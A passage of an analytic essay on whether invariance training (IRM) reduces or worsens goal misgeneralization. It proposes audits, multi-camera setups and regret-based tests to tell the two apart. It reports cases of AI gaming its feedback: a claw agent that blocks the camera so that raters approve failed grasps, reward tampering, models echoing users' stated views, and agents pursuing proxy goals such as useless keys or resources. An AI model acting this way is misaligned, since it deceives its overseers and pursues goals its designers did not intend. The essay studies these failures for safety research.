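| ERM | Accuracy | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Exact IRM | Tone | 80% | 80% | 20% |

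The example breaks one of the conditions that Arjovsky and colleagues place on valid environments. The average label, given its direct causes, must be the same in all of them. They allow the amount of label noise to vary, but a yes-or-no verdict has no separate noise term, so when raters make more mistakes, the average verdict on an accurate answer moves towards zero. If raters gave scores on an open-ended scale, and careless raters were too generous as often as too harsh, the average would not change and IRM could keep accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5 the problem would return, because a mistake about a perfect answer can only lower its score.

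This reply defends the theory, but a developer would still need to find out that the condition had failed. Accuracy on held-out verdicts would not show this. In the example, switching from ERM to IRM lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points in one group and 5 in the other. The drops are the same in the favourable two-bit model of Colored MNIST, where IRM makes the right choice. The group labels don't help either, since a developer can use them to tell which cue is stable but not which one the designers wanted. Arjovsky writes in his thesis that invariance across all possible environments is "a priori unverifiable" without assumptions, because nobody has data from all of them.

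A developer can at least check whether the two groups judge by the same standards. They can have two people from the same group rate each answer. If the two judge independently, given an answer's accuracy and tone, they will disagree on about 9% of answers in the first group and 20% in the second, a gap that suggests the standards differ. But raters who all approve of confident but wrong answers will agree with one another, so an audit by experts is more informative. Auditing 200 answers from each group would usually be enough to distinguish error rates of 5% and 15%.

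The audit also makes a correction possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model of preferences assumes all annotators judge alike, and that researchers often relax this assumption by giving each annotator a separate parameter for how reliably they choose. In the constructed example, we can correct the verdicts by dividing the first group's by 0.9 and the second group's by 0.7. The corrected verdicts on accurate answers then average 1 in both groups, but those on confident answers average 0.67 in the first group and 0.86 in the second. Accuracy is now the invariant cue, so IRM discards tone. The correction works because someone outside the training process has decided what counts as a mistake.

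Developers could also train several models that follow different cues, which *CoinRun* calls diversification. A model that followed accuracy and one that followed tone would disagree on 23% of the first group's answers and 29% of the second's. Carefully judging a few of the answers on which they disagree would show developers which model to use.

Stable proxies could also arise when the environments are different tasks. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. For example, running a shop and organizing a conference have different intended outcomes, but money helps with both. A penalty that keeps only what the tasks share might therefore preserve the goal of getting money. The danger is smaller if the system also receives instructions, because following them then predicts reward in every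 task. Ngo and colleagues mention that InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French, which suggests that a network can learn such a general cue.

### What the label records

Even if raters are careful and use the same standards everywhere, the causes of their ratings may differ from what the designers want. A model that imitates the annotators of cow photographs does what its designers want, but an agent may not if it can influence what its raters see.

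Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Amodei and colleagues (2017) used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the raters approved. The claw's position causes the image, and the image is the direct cause of the raters' approval, which is the label. Whether the claw really holds the ball affects the label only through the image.

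Suppose the camera angle differs between environments. The share of failed attempts that look like successes would then vary, and so would the relation between real grasps and approval. The relation between the image and approval would stay the same. IRM is meant to predict from direct causes, here the image, so it could work as intended and still train the agent to make failed grasps look successful.

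Other evidence suggests that trained systems pick up consistent habits of their raters. Ngo and colleagues cite language models whose text scored very high with a learned reward model but low with people, and others that matched their answers to a user's stated views, true or not. They also report that small language models commonly ignore false labels in their prompts, while larger ones can detect a consistent pattern of false labels and then produce more falsehoods. A more capable model may therefore be better at learning a mistake that all its raters share.

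*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how people often rate an action against the best one available, while a learning algorithm may treat that rating as an immediate reward. The resulting reward function can encourage an agent to stay in states that have no real value. If people in every environment give feedback in this way, comparing environments won't expose the error.

An agent could also corrupt the process that generates its reward signal, which the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) calls reward tampering. Ngo and colleagues note that tampering can earn a high reward whatever the reward function is. A goal such as "maximize the recorded number" would therefore predict reward in every environment, including those where the ratings contain mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a scenario by Shah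 and colleagues in which a system trained on human feedback pursues the mechanism that administers the reward instead of the intended goal.

The evidence for these two problems is uneven. Raters in the claw experiment approved of failures, so the experiment doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback. A system that came to pursue the recorded number after receiving only correct ratings would meet the definition, but that case is hypothetical. Shah and colleagues' game with the coloured spheres provides some evidence against it, because the agent learned a simpler proxy, following the other player, even though the game displayed each player's total reward above its avatar.

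Ordinary training (ERM) has the same weakness because it also predicts the recorded label. Amodei and colleagues' system was trained without an invariance penalty and still learned to produce misleading camera images. IRM would be worse only where ERM would have relied on the intended outcome, for example because a real grasp was easier to recognize than an image that would convince a rater.

A natural remedy is to vary the recording process. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that two cameras film from different angles. Each camera makes a different 10% of the failures look like successes, and half of the raters watch each camera. If the learner doesn't know which camera the rater watched, ERM predicts a 100% chance of approval for a real grasp, 50% for an attempt that fools one camera, and 0% for the rest. An agent that maximizes predicted approval then does best by really grasping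 the ball, unless it finds a way to fool both cameras at once. This predictor is already invariant across the two groups of raters, so exact IRM returns it too, and the IRM penalty adds no protection beyond what the second camera provides.

### A wrong goal in more places

Invariance training could do harm even if it left an agent's goal unchanged, because an agent that plans better also pursues a wrong goal more effectively. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods that usually improve generalization "may be ineffective or harmful" in such cases. The effect of IRM would depend on which part of the agent the penalty is applied to. A penalty on the agent's model of the world could make it more competent without changing its goal, whereas a penalty on its model of reward could change the goal.

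In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels where keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. A more competent agent, able to move more reliably through unfamiliar levels, would collect useless keys in more of them.

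Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent acts competently in 60% of new levels and always pursues the wrong goal when it does. If invariance training raised that share to 90% without changing the goal, the rate of goal misgeneralization would also rise from 60% to 90%. To bring the rate below 60%, the training would also have to correct the goal in more than a third of the levels where the agent acts competently.

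The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives some reason to expect competence to improve more easily than goals. It argues that general capabilities usually reduce the training loss, whereas alignment usually doesn't. It adds that a training environment is almost never what its engineers think it is, because of contaminated labels, bugs and strategies nobody considered.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly* takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI system able to do science is unlikely to misgeneralize seriously. On first seeing a moved coin, the system would notice that its experience fits two hypotheses about the goal. It would give them roughly equal probability, then try each one or ask a person.

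The commenter assumes that the agent wants to know which goal its designers intended. An agent that already pursues the end of the level could understand both hypotheses and have no reason to investigate. As Ngo and colleagues point out, a model doesn't choose its goals, because the training algorithm selects them for low loss and other properties such as simplicity. The commenter may still be right about systems that treat their goal as uncertain, but IRM doesn't create that uncertainty.

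The worry about competence applies equally to larger networks, more data and better exploration, so it is a weak reason to avoid IRM in particular. It is a stronger reason not to treat good performance in new conditions as evidence that a system has the right goal, unless the test can distinguish that goal from its proxies.

### Observations that would tell help from harm

Such a test would put the intended goal and the proxy in different places and record which one the agent reaches. The table shows hypothetical results for an agent with ordinary training and three ways invariance training could change them.

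| Outcome of training | Reaches the intended goal | Reaches the proxy instead | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Invariance improves the goal | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Invariance worsens the goal | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Invariance improves only competence | 26% | 64% | 10% |

In the last row, the agent reaches the intended goal in 29% of the trials in which it reaches either destination, the same proportion as after ordinary training. It reaches the intended goal slightly more often overall, so an average reward would make the result look like an improvement. The proportion separates a change in the agent's goal from a change in its competence, as long as the two destinations are about equally hard to reach.

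When human raters provide the reward, the test also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses a suitable design for simulated tasks. The researchers trained agents on a proxy reward and scored them on the true one, for nine pairs of rewards in four environments, including traffic control and epidemic management. They recorded whether the true reward fell and whether it fell suddenly. For the claw, an equivalent measure would be a sensor that detects whether the claw is holding the ball.

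*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) comes closer to the experiment IRM needs, because it compares how training objectives affect goal misgeneralization. Regret is the difference between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent earns. Suppose the coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points and is somewhere other than the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses an average of only 0.01 points, so training for average reward does little to correct it. Its regret in the rare level is 10 points, so training to minimize the largest regret puts heavy weight on that level.

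The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the maximum expected regret. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied levels misgeneralized. Current regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy. Unlike IRM, regret-based training doesn't require the proxy's reliability to differ between groups. It can work with only a few levels that separate the proxy from the goal, if it finds them.

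The nearest test of invariance on language models comes from Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. Their method alternates between two steps during reinforcement learning:

1. Train a classifier to divide the model's responses into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible.
2. Train the language model to increase its average reward while reducing the difference between the groups.

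This is closer to risk extrapolation than to IRM, since it equalizes performance instead of requiring one classifier to be optimal in every environment. Zheng and colleagues report more stable training and better generalization than with standard PPO, for both a general assistant and summarization. But the rewards come from a learned reward model. If the reward model overvalues long answers in both groups, a language model that pads every answer satisfies the constraint.

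For the harder group, Zheng and colleagues also weaken the penalty for moving too far from the original model. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes this penalty, partly to keep responses within the range where the reward model is accurate. With a weaker penalty, the language model can improve more on hard questions, but it can also exploit errors in the reward model more. Scores from the same reward model could not distinguish these effects.

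No published experiment appears to have tested whether IRM and ERM lead equally competent agents to pursue different goals. Any difference might be small, since *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* notes that penalty-based versions of IRM often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM. Two versions of CoinRun could test this directly. In the first, the coin would always earn its reward, but reaching the end of the level would predict reward less reliably in some groups of levels than in others. In the second, reaching the end would predict reward equally well in every group, but errors in recording the coin's reward would be more common in some groups than in others. If the arguments on both sides are right, IRM should make agents more likely than ERM would to pursue the coin in the first version and less likely in the second.
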